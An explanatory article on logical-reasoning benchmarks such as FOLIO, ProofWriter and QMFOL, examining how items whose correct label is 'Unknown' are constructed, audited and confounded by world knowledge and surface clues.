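# Do language models answer "Unknown" when a premise is missing? Testing entailment from given text against world knowledge

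## What does it mean for the right answer to be "Unknown"?

Researchers often test whether a language model can reason by giving it a few statements to take as true, called premises, and asking whether a further statement is True, False or Unknown. The right answer is Unknown when the premises neither prove nor disprove the further statement, even if the model learned elsewhere that it is true. The exercise therefore tests both whether a model can draw conclusions from a text and whether it can keep what the text establishes separate from what it already knows.

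Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FOLIO*, published 1,430 of these exercises, which students and researchers wrote largely by hand and mostly in line with real-world facts. One of them concerns a man named William Dickinson. The parts that matter are these:

- Dickinson attended Westminster School and then the University of Edinburgh.
- The University of Edinburgh is in the United Kingdom.
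- *To judge:* both of the schools Dickinson attended were in the United Kingdom.

The exercise gives no location for Westminster School, so the right answer is Unknown. People who have heard of the school may want to answer True because it is in London, where King's College London's *Westminster School*, a short catalogue entry, lists it.

### The three labels

Each question gives the model *premises*, which it must take as true, and a *conclusion* to judge, which some papers call the hypothesis. The premises *entail* the conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. A situation is any consistent way things could be, even if it is very different from the actual world.

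Logicians write P ⊨ C for "the premises P entail the conclusion C", P ⊭ C for "they do not", and ¬C for the negation of C, "it is not the case that C". The labels are then:

- **True**: P ⊨ C.
- **False**: P ⊨ ¬C.
- **Unknown**: P ⊭ C and P ⊭ ¬C.

Names for the third label vary. FOLIO's data files have "Uncertain", and other tests have "neutral".

False requires as much proof as True, because the premises must entail the statement's negation. Schoelkopf and colleagues illustrate all three labels with a story about wild turkeys. Its premises list six types of wild turkey, state that Tom is a wild turkey, and rule out five types for him. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True, since only that type is left. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False, since a premise denies it. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown, because the premises don't mention Joey.

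The definition covers more situations than people tend to expect. Another FOLIO item has the premises "All humans are mortal" and "All Greeks are humans", and the conclusion "Some Greeks are mortal". The label is Uncertain because if there were no Greeks, both premises would still be true but the conclusion would be false.

The three labels don't cover a fourth case, in which the premises contradict one another. No situation then makes all the premises true, so there can be no counterexample, and the premises entail every conclusion and its negation. FOLIO contains at least one such error, in the formulas for a student named James, which include both that he works in the lab and that he does not.

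### The Dickinson item in symbols

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about things, their properties and the relations between them. A relation comes first and the things it connects follow in brackets, so LocatedIn(edinburgh, uk) reads "Edinburgh is located in the UK". The sign ∧ means "and". The Dickinson premises come out as three formulas:

1. Attended(dickinson, westminster)
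2. Attended(dickinson, edinburgh)
3. LocatedIn(edinburgh, uk)

The conclusion joins four claims:

Attended(dickinson, westminster) ∧ LocatedIn(westminster, uk) ∧ Attended(dickinson, edinburgh) ∧ LocatedIn(edinburgh, uk)

The formulas omit the order in which he attended the schools because the conclusion does not depend on it. Three of the four claims are premises. The fourth, LocatedIn(westminster, uk), is not a premise and cannot be derived from the premises.

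To show that the answer is Unknown, it is enough to find two situations that both fit the premises, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false. Failing to find a derivation is not enough, because a cleverer reasoner might find one.

| Statement | School in London | School in Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Dickinson attended Westminster School | true | true |
| Dickinson attended the University of Edinburgh | true | true |
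| The University of Edinburgh is in the UK | true | true |
| Westminster School is in the UK | true | false |
| **Conclusion:** both schools were in the UK | true | false |

The London column rules out the label False because the premises and the conclusion both hold there, and the Philadelphia column rules out True because the premises hold there but the conclusion doesn't. The Philadelphia column is historically wrong, but that doesn't affect entailment, which concerns every situation that fits the premises and not only the actual one. This is easier to see when an argument of the same logical form uses invented names. If Blen attended Tarrow and then Osk, and Osk is in Verria, nobody would conclude that Tarrow is in Verria too.

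If we add LocatedIn(westminster, uk) as a fourth premise, the Philadelphia column no longer fits, all four claims in the conclusion are premises, and the label becomes True. If we add ¬LocatedIn(westminster, uk) instead, the label becomes False. A *missing premise* is a statement, like either of these, that the question does not give but that would settle the conclusion if added. A model's *world knowledge* is the facts it has from training rather than from the question. The Dickinson item makes it easy to supply a missing premise from world knowledge without noticing.

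People supply more than one, in fact. The catalogue entry places the school in London, and that fact alone would leave the label at Unknown. To get from London to the United Kingdom, a strict reasoner also needs the premise that London is in the United Kingdom, and a rule about places:

∀x ∀y ∀z ((LocatedIn(x, y) ∧ LocatedIn(y, z)) → LocatedIn(x, z))

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models*, give a simpler formula of the same type, ∀x (Dog(x) ⇒ Animal(x)), which means "for every x, if x is a dog, then x is an animal". The rule about places is that if one place is in a second and the second is in a third, then the first is in the third. This is so obvious that writers forget to state it. Schoelkopf and colleagues had a review stage for adding common knowledge that the reasoning required, and they mention this property of "LocatedIn" as an example.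 An item about a cove in Antarctica includes the rule among its premises. Zhang and colleagues later dropped some of FOLIO's items, partly because they still lacked common knowledge.

### Open and closed worlds

Whether "Unknown" is the right answer depends on how we treat missing information. The *open-world assumption* treats a statement that can't be derived from the premises as undetermined, while the *closed-world assumption* treats it as false. People make the closed-world assumption when they read a train timetable and conclude that there is no 3:15 train because none is listed. Many databases work the same way.

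The closed-world assumption gives the answer False for Dickinson. The premises do not entail LocatedIn(westminster, uk), so that claim counts as false, and the conclusion joins four claims, so it is false if any one of them is. The open-world answer is Unknown. The closed-world answer is a poor one here because the same reasoning implies that Westminster School is not in any country. The closed-world assumption suits a timetable because the railway company tries to list every train, but nobody wrote the Dickinson premises as a complete list of where schools are.

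FOLIO follows the open-world assumption, as the turkey story shows. No premise mentions Joey, so FOLIO labels the claim that he is a wild turkey Unknown. Under a closed-world assumption, the label would be False. Tom's answer comes from eliminating the alternatives, which doesn't require a closed-world assumption because a premise states that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six types.

The closed-world assumption, in this simple form, can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose the turkey story had the extra premise that Joey is a wild turkey, and nothing more about him. The premises would then entail that Joey is one of the six types, but not which one. Since no single type can be derived for him, the assumption makes each of the six false, which contradicts his being one of them. Under the open-world assumption, each of the six is Unknown.

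The conventions also differ in which answers a new premise can change. With an open world, a premise consistent with the earlier ones can change only an Unknown. With a closed world, it can also change a False to a True, as adding the school's location does in the Dickinson example.

### What Unknown does not mean

"Not entailed" is easy to confuse with "false". One FOLIO item has these premises: some mammals have teeth, platypuses have no teeth, platypuses are mammals, and humans have teeth. The conclusion "Platypuses are reptiles" is false in the actual world, but its label is Uncertain because no premise rules out an animal being both a mammal and a reptile. "Humans are mammals" is true but also labeled Uncertain, so the label alone does not show whether a conclusion is true in the actual world.

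The right answer can be Unknown even when the conclusion is very unlikely or almost certain, because a conclusion is entailed only if it holds in every situation that fits the premises. One item includes the premise "People feel tired when they get the flu" and asks about the conclusion "No one gets the flu". That conclusion is very unlikely, but the label is Uncertain because the premise only covers what happens if someone gets the flu, and it would still be true if nobody ever did. The Dickinson conclusion is close to certain for anyone who knows London, but the premises do not entail it either.

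Unknown describes how the premises relate to the conclusion, not how confident the model is, and a model can be entirely confident that it is the right label. For the Dickinson item, a good reasoner should be sure that both schools were in the United Kingdom and equally sure that the answer is Unknown. If the premises do settle the question, Unknown is the wrong answer, even if a model is unsure whether to choose True or False.

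### Two opposite errors

An *unsupported answer* is True or False where Unknown is correct. Examples are answering True about Dickinson's schools and False about whether the platypuses are reptiles. World knowledge is a likely cause in both cases, but it isn't the only possible one. A model that has no world knowledge about Joey could still answer False about him if it treats anything that doesn't follow from the text as false.

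An *unwarranted Unknown* is the opposite mistake: answering Unknown when the premises entail the conclusion or its negation. Zhang and colleagues work through an example adapted from FOLIO. The premises are that all monkeys are mammals, every animal is either a monkey or a bird, all birds can fly, anything that can fly has wings, and Rock is an animal but not a mammal. The conclusion to test is that Rock has wings. The correct answer is True. Rock is not a mammal, so Rock is not a monkey. Rock is an animal, so Rock must be a bird, and therefore can fly and has wings. A model that looked only for a direct statement would answer Unknown, because no single premise links Rock to wings.

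Removing the few words that say Rock is not a mammal changes the correct answer to Unknown, because Rock could then be a wingless monkey. A model that has merely become more cautious will do better on this shortened version and worse on the full one, so fewer errors on one version is weak evidence of improvement unless someone also counts the errors on the other.

The same two mistakes can do harm outside logic exercises, when someone asks what a document establishes. Suppose a tenant asks whether her lease allows a dog, and the lease has no clause about animals. Answering "yes, most leases do" is a guess based on leases in general, and answering "no, it is not listed" assumes that the lease lists everything she is allowed to do. The lease alone does not settle the question, and she needs to know that before she checks the local law or writes to the landlord.

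Suppose a doctor uses a patient's record to check the statement "She is not allergic to any penicillin." If no entry mentions allergies, the answer is Unknown, because perhaps nobody asked her about them. But if one entry lists an allergy to amoxicillin and another states that amoxicillin is a penicillin, the answer is False, and a model that answers Unknown has missed an allergy the doctor needed to know about.

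## How are questions whose answer is "Unknown" made?

A test writer can label an item True after finding one proof, but can label it Unknown only after making sure that neither the conclusion nor its negation can be proved from the premises. If the writer overlooks a chain of premises that proves either one, the label is wrong. Test makers have tried to rule out such proofs in several ways, from using programs that derive everything a story implies to writing each story by hand and then running a prover on it.

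### Programs that write both the story and the label

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, built RuleTaker, a large set of computer-generated puzzles. For each puzzle, their program randomly draws up to 16 facts, such as "Alan is blue", and up to 9 rules, such as "All rough people are green". It then applies the rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts. Each puzzle mentions only a few names and attributes, so this process always ends, leaving a complete list of what can be derived. The facts and rules are formulas, which the program turns into English using fixed sentence patterns.

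RuleTaker has only the labels True and False. Half of its questions are about statements the program derived, or their negations. The other half are about statements it could not derive, which count as false under the closed-world assumption. In one story, Dave is green and rough, and no rule leads from either property to being blue. The label for "Dave is blue" is False, although nothing in the story rules it out.

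In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) released closed-world and open-world versions of puzzles of this kind. They recomputed the labels for the open-world version, marking a statement True if it is among the derived statements, False if its negation is, and Unknown if neither is. "Dave is blue" is therefore labelled Unknown.

These labels can be wrong, however, because the list can miss implications. One of the open-world stories contains the sentences "The lion is not big" and "If something chases the lion then it is big." It follows that the lion does not chase itself, because otherwise it would be big. Tafjord and colleagues print all nine implications that their method finds in this story, and this one is not among them. Their method follows Datalog, a database language in which rules run only from condition to consequence, so it never derives "does not chase" from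 "not big". "The lion chases the lion" would therefore get the label Unknown, although it is False by the definition of entailment, and a model that correctly answered False would be marked wrong.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI*, used a richer logic, with "or", "if and only if" and "there is someone who". A program fills logical templates with names and adjectives and turns them into rough English, and people then correct the grammar and remove ambiguities. LogicNLI also has a fourth label, Paradox, for cases where the premises prove both a statement and its negation. A model that finds a proof of the statement therefore has to look for a proof of the negation as well, whereas with only three labels it could stop at the first proof.

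Tian and colleagues use only reasoning "from cause to effect", which raises the same concern as the lion example. In their sample item, the premises imply that Alan is grieving, and one rule is that anyone who is alive is neither grieving nor worrisome. It follows that Alan is not alive, but only by reasoning backwards from the rule. If the restriction also applies to the labels, "Alan is alive" would be labelled neutral.

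RuleTaker's program writes a random story and then derives what follows from it. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, FLD, that builds the proof first. It picks an inference step at random, attaches another step to it, and continues until it has a tree with the premises at the leaves and the conclusion at the root. The steps come from a complete set, meaning that chains of them can reproduce every valid inference in first-order logic, including the backwards step that the lion story needs.

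The program can make an item with any label from one tree. For True, it gives the leaves as premises and the root as the conclusion. For False, it negates the root. For Unknown, it drops some of the leaves, so that the conclusion "cannot be proved or disproved by the proof sequence". This condition covers only the proof that the program built. Dropping a leaf breaks that proof, but other proofs may still work.

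### Stories written by hand

FOLIO, the source of the Dickinson item, took 980 hours of human work. It contains 487 stories, each a set of premises with several conclusions to judge. Writers made up 304 of the stories on topics they found on random Wikipedia pages. For the other 183, a program first chained together syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and one conclusion. It used only the 24 valid types of syllogism, out of 256 logically distinct types, and added "and", "or" and "if". The writers then replaced the letters in the resulting templates with nouns and phrases from everyday life. Most conclusions in the Wikipedia stories need one to five premises, and most in the template stories need five to eight.

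The FOLIO team also screened the stories for factual errors, bias and stereotypes, and rewrote the 39.2% that had at least one of these problems.

The writers translated every sentence into a formula, and an inference engine checked that the formulas were well formed and agreed with the labels. A theorem prover, a program that tests whether a formula follows from others, can check a label in two runs. It tries to prove the conclusion from the premises in one run and the conclusion's negation in the other. If both attempts fail, the label is Unknown.

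For first-order logic in general, no program can always determine that a proof does not exist, so a prover may search forever. People therefore set a time limit and treat "no proof found in time" as "no proof". The risk of missing a proof this way is probably minor for stories as short as FOLIO's.

The translation is a bigger one, because the engine works only on the formulas, not the English. The FOLIO team found that one sentence can have several translations that are not equivalent, since a writer may or may not include information that the sentence merely suggests. Leaving such information out can only push a label towards Unknown, because a prover can prove less from fewer premises. If the writer omits something that every reader takes the sentence to mean, the engine will confirm Unknown for a conclusion that readers consider settled. Some of FOLIO's labels are disputed because of omissions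 like this.

### Logic first, wording second

Writing questions by hand is slow, and templates produce monotonous text. In more recent tests, a program builds the logic and a language model writes the sentences.

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, made the 1,500 items of ProverQA in this way. A language model first writes a background story about an invented person, say Sawyer, around a random keyword such as "elegant". A program then builds the logic, starting from the conclusion. It fixes the conclusion's truth value, samples a rule that leads to it, and uses the prover Prover9 to work out what values the rule's conditions must have. It then samples a rule for each condition, and so on until the chain is long enough. Finally, the language model replaces the symbols with properties like "is a poet" and writes everything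 out.

ProverQA also includes unsettled statements in items whose final answer is True or False. Suppose a rule is that Sawyer is famous if exactly one of two things holds, and the story establishes one but leaves the other open. The rule looks useful, but a solver has to notice that it can't be applied and reach the answer another way.

In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted finer control over the difficulty. Their formulas use only properties of single things, such as "x is dark", and not relations, such as "x is located in y", so the Dickinson item could not occur in their test. With this restriction, a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows, which is not true of first-order logic in general.

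Their method is easiest to follow on a small example. Take a bakery with two rules:

1. Every loaf that is round and dark was baked on Monday. In symbols, Round ∧ Dark → Monday.
2. Every loaf baked on Monday is salted or seeded, or both. In symbols, Monday → Salted ∨ Seeded.

Together they give a rule that appears nowhere in the text, Round ∧ Dark → Salted ∨ Seeded. Zheng and colleagues call this the implicit rule, and they make items of every label from it by choosing which parts to state as facts and which to ask about. For one particular loaf, the items could be these:

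| Facts about the loaf | Conclusion to judge | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It is round. | If it is dark, it is salted or seeded. | True |
| It is round. | It is dark, and it is neither salted nor seeded. | False |
| It is round and dark. | It is seeded. | Unknown |
| It is round and seeded. | It is dark. | Unknown |

In the third row, the facts satisfy the whole condition of the implicit rule, so the loaf must be salted or seeded. The conclusion states only one of these options. The premises allow a loaf with either property alone, so the answer is Unknown. This method works only while at least two options remain possible. If the story added that the loaf is not salted, "It is seeded" would become True.

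The fourth row states the rule's consequence and asks about its condition. A dark, round, seeded loaf baked on Monday fits the premises. A pale, round, seeded loaf baked on Tuesday also fits, because neither rule applies to it. Anyone who answers True has read "dark round loaves are salted or seeded" as saying that only dark loaves are, a mistake called affirming the consequent.

Both recipes produce items that seem to contain all the necessary information and can lead a careless reasoner to a specific wrong answer. They are rather different from items whose premises don't mention the subject.

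Zheng and colleagues made 2,880 items by varying the number of rules in the chain, the number of "and" and "or" branches, the number of irrelevant rules, and the topic. Each label has 960 items.

### Translating the text back

A language model that puts a formula into English can make mistakes, such as turning an "or" into an "and" or skipping a rule. Zheng and colleagues criticize ProverQA because it is unclear whether the English preserves the logic. Their own program checks this by having a language model translate the finished English back into formulas. The model has to work out for itself which properties the text mentions. The prover Vampire then labels the new formulas, and the program keeps the item if this label matches the intended one. Otherwise, it rewords the item and, after too many failures, discards it.

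The check can miss an item in which two errors cancel out. The wording model might write that Monday's loaves are salted *and* seeded, which makes "It is seeded" True. If the model that translates the sentence back misreads "and" as "or", the prover returns Unknown and the faulty item passes. Zheng and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, in both directions, so the same misunderstanding of a phrase could affect both. They inspected 50 random items by hand and found no inconsistency, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of almost 6%, or about 170 faulty items in the whole set.

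The check is also weaker for Unknown items than for the rest, because it compares labels rather than formulas. A True item passes only if the formulas still contain a proof after two translations, while an Unknown item passes if they contain none, and almost any mistake can remove a proof. If the wording model left out the rule about Monday's loaves, "It is seeded" would still be Unknown, and the item would pass even though the "or" that made it difficult was gone.

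A prover also cannot detect that two properties are related by meaning, because the formulas represent them only as different letters. One QMFOL item, labeled Unknown, has the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and the conclusion that no natural number is a Mersenne number. But Mersenne numbers are by definition one less than a power of 2, such as 3, 7 and 31, so they are odd, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking answered True for that reason. Zheng and colleagues count this as an error caused by external knowledge. However, the item breaks their own instructions to the wording model, which required all properties to be independent of one another.

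### Deleting a premise

Another method is to start from an item that has a proof and delete a premise that the proof needs. FLD's dropped leaves are an example. This method is attractive because it produces a matched pair of items with the same conclusion and nearly the same text, one True and one Unknown. A model that judges only by whether the conclusion sounds plausible will give both the same answer and get at least one of them wrong.

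Deleting a premise from a True item can leave it True or make it Unknown, but not False. In an open world, adding a premise that is consistent with the others can change only an Unknown label, so if the item were False without the deleted premise, it would still be False with it.

It is still True whenever a second proof survives, and this can happen in ways that are easy to overlook. FLD's distractors, the irrelevant premises that it adds to make items harder, show how. Morishita and colleagues construct some of them by changing a real premise slightly. Their example is (A ∧ B) → C as the real premise and (¬A ∧ B) → C as the distractor. Suppose the full item has these premises:

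- A
- B
- (A ∧ B) → C
- (¬A ∧ B) → C

The intended proof of C uses the first three premises. Deleting A and labeling the item Unknown would be a mistake, because C still follows: if A is true, the third premise gives C, and if A is false, the fourth does. The fourth premise was supposed to be an irrelevant distractor, but it makes A unnecessary. A program that generates items like this needs to run a prover on the shortened version before it labels it Unknown.

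There is a general way to tell which premises are safe to delete. *Minimal* here means that nothing in a set of premises is superfluous. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) defines an inference as minimal if no proper subset of its premises proves the conclusion. Now let M₁, …, Mₖ be all the minimal subsets of the premises that entail the conclusion. If we delete a premise p, the conclusion still follows exactly when at least one of these subsets does not contain p. So the label becomes Unknown if and only if

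p ∈ M₁ ∩ … ∩ Mₖ.

The FLD example has two minimal subsets. One contains A, B and (A ∧ B) → C, and the other contains B and the two rules. Both include B and (A ∧ B) → C, so deleting either of these makes the answer Unknown. Deleting only A or only the distractor does not change the answer. When the minimal subsets share no premise, the test writer has to remove at least one from each to make the answer Unknown.

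*Certify What You Plant* (2026) applies this idea to existing tests, using a solver that lists every minimal premise set. The solver works on any test whose items come with formulas. The paper also distinguishes an item's planted depth, the length of the proof that the generator built in, from its certified depth, the number of steps that appear in every proof. An item with two ten-step proofs that share no steps has a planted depth of ten and a certified depth of zero.

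Questions in synthetic stories often have more than one proof. Tafjord and colleagues report that some of their questions have over 3,000. In one of their stories, the rule "All smart people are rough" appears twice, so deleting one copy doesn't change any answers.

The same story illustrates the reverse procedure, which starts from an Unknown item and looks for the missing premise. Tafjord and colleagues used a theorem prover to test, for every possible single fact, whether adding it would make the conclusion True. For the conclusion "Dave is rough", their answer lists two missing facts, either of which would be enough: that Dave is smart, or that he is young, because young people are smart in this story. Another rule says that all white people are smart, so "Dave is white" would also be enough, but the printed answer omits it. On average their questions have only about one such fact, and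 for some no single fact is enough.

Clark and colleagues used deletion on RuleTaker before there was an open-world version. For 5,904 questions with provable answers, they removed each sentence of the story in turn, which gave 113,978 altered items. Of these, 20,746 had lost a critical sentence, meaning one that every proof uses. RoBERTa, the language model they had trained on the puzzles, changed its answer from True to False in 81% of the cases where it should have. When the missing sentence was irrelevant, it kept the answer True more than 99% of the time.

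They left out stories with negation because, under the closed-world assumption, deleting a fact can make something else true. If we delete "Alan is rough", Alan counts as not rough, and a rule about people who are not rough then applies to him.

### Keeping world knowledge out, or letting it in

PrOntoQA, the test in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), uses invented categories so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows. In one item, Alex is a zumpus, zumpuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are wumpuses, wumpuses are impuses, every impus is a dumpus, and no dumpus is hot. The question is whether Alex is hot, and the answer is False. PrOntoQA offers only True and False, but deleting "Every impus is a dumpus" would create a matched item whose answer is Unknown. The chain would then stop at impus, and nothing else in the story bears on whether Alex is hot.

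FLD uses real words but combines them at random, which gives premises like "the massicot is not a kind of a lodger". Nobody has a prior opinion about such premises, but they are hard to read, and trouble reading them may be mistaken for trouble reasoning. Clark and colleagues went further and replaced every word of the RuleTaker puzzles with a random word. RoBERTa, trained and tested on these, scored 83.3%, compared with 99.3% on the normal text. Strange text can therefore lower a model's score by many points even when the logic is the same. The drop is not evidence that factual knowledge had been helping, because the replacement destroyed the grammar along with the meaning.

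RuleTaker and LogicNLI use ordinary names and adjectives in arbitrary rules such as "Big people are rough." A model has no facts about a character such as Bob, but it does have associations with "big" and "rough". ProverQA is more realistic. Its people are invented, but the language model that writes its rules first states each one in a general form, such as "Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both", and judges whether it is plausible. This example fails because there are other professions, so the item uses a rule about only one character, Sawyer. The check prevents the story from contradicting world knowledge, but a model being tested could still use a plausible general rule that the story leaves out.

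FOLIO deliberately uses real places and people, and its premises are mostly true. Qi and colleagues object that models can then answer from memory without reasoning. This is a serious flaw for True items, because memory and logic give the same answer and the score doesn't show which one the model used. But real-world content makes an Unknown item like the Dickinson one informative, because memory suggests True and a model can reach Unknown only by attending to the premises. An item about zumpuses can test whether a model detects a missing premise, but not whether it would supply that premise from world knowledge.

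Even so, one wrong answer about Westminster School doesn't prove that world knowledge caused the error, because the model might have made the same mistake about a school in the invented Verria. To test this, an experimenter has to use the same logical form with both real and invented terms, or with true content in one version and false content in another. PrOntoQA includes true and false versions as well as an invented one.

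### Clues that give the label away

A model can also get Unknown items right without reasoning if a surface feature of the text correlates with the label. The Joey question in FOLIO's turkey story is an obvious example, because Joey's name doesn't appear in the premises. A model that answers Unknown whenever the conclusion contains a new word will get it right.

That clue is almost always reliable, for a logical reason. If consistent premises never mention a property, we can change which things have it without making any premise false, so the premises don't determine whether a particular thing has it. If they never mention Joey, anything they imply about him they also imply about everything else. The exceptions are conclusions like "If Joey is a wild turkey, then he belongs to one of the six types", which is True because it holds for anyone. A test with many absent words and few such exceptions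 is mostly a test of word matching. The Dickinson item is better in this respect, since its premises mention both schools and the United Kingdom but don't connect one of the schools to the country.

Deletion can introduce the same clue by accident. If only the deleted premise mentioned a word in the conclusion, that word's absence from the remaining premises can identify the Unknown version. This version is also one sentence shorter than its partner, which a writer can fix by replacing the deleted premise with an irrelevant sentence.

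The grammar of the conclusion can also be a clue to the answer, and QMFOL's recipes seem to allow this. In the bakery table, the True conclusion is an "if" sentence, the False one is several claims joined by "and", some of them negative, and the Unknown ones are plain statements. This pattern follows from the formulas that Zheng and colleagues give for each label, and their three sample conclusions fit it. A model seeing the test for the first time would have no way to use the pattern, but one trained on thousands of such items could learn it and do well without using the premises.

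LogicNLI has equal numbers of each label, which is a sensible precaution. Tian and colleagues also used different names and adjectives for training and testing, so that a model could not raise its score by learning that, say, "worrisome" often goes with the label "neutral". But labels that are balanced overall can still be unbalanced within part of a test. RuleTaker has as many True answers as False ones, yet most of its questions that need long proofs are True. When Clark and colleagues trained a model only on questions that it could answer by looking up a fact, it learned to answer False whenever the story did not state something. On questions that needed four or five steps, it scored 10% to 11%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If most of those answers had been False instead, the same habit would have earned a high score without any reasoning.

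The standard way to look for such clues is to train a simple classifier on the conclusions alone and test it on new ones. If three labels are equally common, guessing gives 33%, and a score well above that means the conclusions reveal something about the labels. With matched pairs, the classifier cannot get more than half right, because each conclusion occurs once with each of two labels. A second classifier, trained only on the premises, can detect traces of the deletion, such as a shorter text.

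Checking the test for flaws using only the conclusions requires a trained classifier. Asking a chat model to judge a conclusion without premises is a different experiment, because almost nothing follows from no premises, so Unknown is the correct answer to nearly every item. If the model answers True anyway, its answer reflects what it learned about the world and doesn't show whether the test has a flaw.

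Clark and colleagues ran a related check on RuleTaker by training an older, simpler kind of model that mainly matches words in the question with words in the story. It scored between 58% and 73% on the five datasets, where guessing gives 50%, and they concluded that the puzzles are not trivially solvable. That seems right, but the simple model still reached 64% on the dataset with the longest proofs, so a model can beat guessing by 14 points there with little or no reasoning.

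## Should a well-known fact count as a premise?

Unknown is the correct label for the Dickinson item only if readers may not use their own knowledge of where Westminster School is. Careful people disagree about whether they may. Some influential tests older than FOLIO let readers use common knowledge, and people who read FOLIO's items the same way think some of its labels are wrong.

### Strict readers and ordinary readers

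In 2005, researchers started a series of competitions called Recognising Textual Entailment, in which programs read a short text and judged whether a second statement followed from it. The guidelines allowed common background knowledge and counted a statement as following if a typical reader would infer from the text that it was most likely true. *Decomposing Semantic Inferences* (Cabrio and Magnini, 2013) describes this as an applied notion, alongside the formal approaches, that serves practical applications.

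It departs from strict entailment by allowing conclusions that are merely likely and by letting readers add facts. Someone could accept one of these departures and reject the other. The Dickinson item involves only added facts, because the conclusion is certain once a reader adds where the school is.

A group of linguists thought the definition was too loose to build a test on. An inference can rest on the meaning of the words, the assumption that the writer is being cooperative, knowledge about the world, or several of these, and they wanted test makers to distinguish between them. In *Robust Textual Inference*, the Stanford researcher Christopher Manning (2006) defended relying on ordinary readers' judgment. He described the task as drawing the conclusions a human would from a text, using whatever common sense knowledge that takes. His example is a text about Romano Prodi meeting US President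 George Bush. Many readers would conclude that an Italian politician met Bush, but a strict reader would not, because the text doesn't give Prodi's nationality.

Both sides had a practical reason. If a program misses the conclusion about the Italian politician, a researcher wants to know whether it misread the sentence or lacked information about Prodi, and she can't find out from a test that mixes the two. But someone searching for Italian politicians who met Bush wants to find this text and doesn't care which kind of knowledge the program used.

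The ordinary reader's rule later went into MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs on which many developers train models for this task. *When Truth Matters* (Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues, 2023) reports that MNLI's creators asked people to write statements that were definitely correct, "Using only this description and what you know about the world". Gubelmann and colleagues presume that this was to allow implicit but uncontroversial premises. They also point out that models trained on MNLI learn its notion of inference. FOLIO counts following this convention as an error.

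People also disagree when given the same instructions. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that disagreements about inferences persist when researchers collect more ratings and give raters more context, so carelessness can't explain all of them. Other researchers have since proposed a fourth label, "complicated", for such cases. A majority vote hides this disagreement. If 60 of 100 people answer True and 40 answer Unknown, the item gets the label True, although the 40 may have correctly followed a different rule.

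Let P be the premises and K the set of facts that a reader may add. The three labels keep their definitions, except that P ∪ K replaces P.

K is empty for a strict reader, while for an ordinary reader it contains whatever everyone knows. If P and K are consistent, the added facts can change only Unknown answers, so the ordinary reader will never find more Unknown items than the strict reader and will usually find fewer.

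### What the FOLIO audit removed

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 534 FOLIO items, all from the stories based on Wikipedia pages, and excluded 74 of them, or 14%. They gave five reasons:

| Reason for excluding the item | Number | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge is missing or contradicted | 9 | Zaha Hadid's year of birth |
| Too ambiguous for a clear answer | 37 | Whether a treated stonefish sting will kill |
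| The premises are inconsistent | 2 | Dickinson's seat in Parliament |
| Vague premises or typing errors | 2 | "Palstave" and "paalstab" |
| The label is wrong | 24 | Michael Crichton's film about robots |

The count of 37 ambiguous items is a little uncertain. Zhang and colleagues list only 32 item numbers, but the total of 74 requires 37.

The premises of the Hadid item include that the architect Zaha Hadid was born on 31 October 1950 in Baghdad. The conclusion is that she was born in 1982. The label that came out of the formulas is Unknown, while people answer False. In simplified form, the premise is BornIn(hadid, 1950) and the conclusion is BornIn(hadid, 1982). Nothing in first-order logic prevents both from being true, just as somebody can visit Rome in two different years. To reach False, a prover would need two more premises:

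1. ∀x ∀y ∀z ((BornIn(x, y) ∧ BornIn(x, z)) → y = z)
2. 1950 ≠ 1982

The first premise is that nobody has two different birth years. The second is that 1950 and 1982 are different years. A prover needs even this obvious fact stated, because it treats "1950" and "1982" only as names, and two names can refer to the same thing.

In the Athens item, the premises are that the painter Bernarda Bryson Shahn was born in Athens, Ohio, and that people born there are Americans. The conclusion is that she was born in Greece. FOLIO's label is Unknown, but Zhang and colleagues think it should be False. A hasty reader who remembers only that Athens is in Greece might answer True, so the item can get any of the three labels, depending on what outside knowledge the reader adds.

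Zhang and colleagues add the fact that Greece is not in Ohio. Strictly speaking, this is the wrong fact, since it leaves open whether Ohio is in Greece. A reader needs to know that Athens, Ohio, is outside Greece and that nobody is born in two separate places. The premise about Americans doesn't help, because Americans can be born in Greece. What Zhang and colleagues meant is clear, but people who rely on common knowledge often don't notice exactly which facts they are using.

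Sometimes the fact Zhang and colleagues use is false. Another excluded item has the premises that the Croton River watershed is the drainage basin of the Croton River, and that water from the watershed flows to the Bronx. The conclusion is that water from the river flows to the Bronx. FOLIO labels the conclusion Unknown. Zhang and colleagues argue that the label should be True because "It is common knowledge that water from a river flows to its drainage basin." This is backwards, since a drainage basin is the land from which water flows into the river. The premises leave open whether the water that reaches the Bronx ever passed through the river, so Unknown was a reasonable label.

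The audit also includes an item that FOLIO was too generous in labeling True. The premises are that the Golden State Warriors won the NBA finals and that a team that wins will have more income. The conclusion is that the Warriors will have more income "for gate receipts". Zhang and colleagues object that no premise mentions gate receipts. They therefore read this item strictly, but read others in the ordinary way.

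The ambiguous items make up half of the exclusions, and Zhang and colleagues print three of them, all labeled Unknown. In the stonefish item, the premises are that stings cause death if untreated, and that the treatment is heat or an antivenom. The conclusion is that if you step on a stonefish and apply heat, the sting will cause death. Zhang and colleagues comment that heat should help but isn't certain to prevent death. This is a strange reason to exclude the item, because it strongly supports the label Unknown. Their comments on the other two, about a punk guitarist's band and how cancer researchers rank mutations, also end by noting that something is possible or not certain. If the other ambiguous items are similar, the audit removed many sound Unknown items, probably including some of the more difficult ones.

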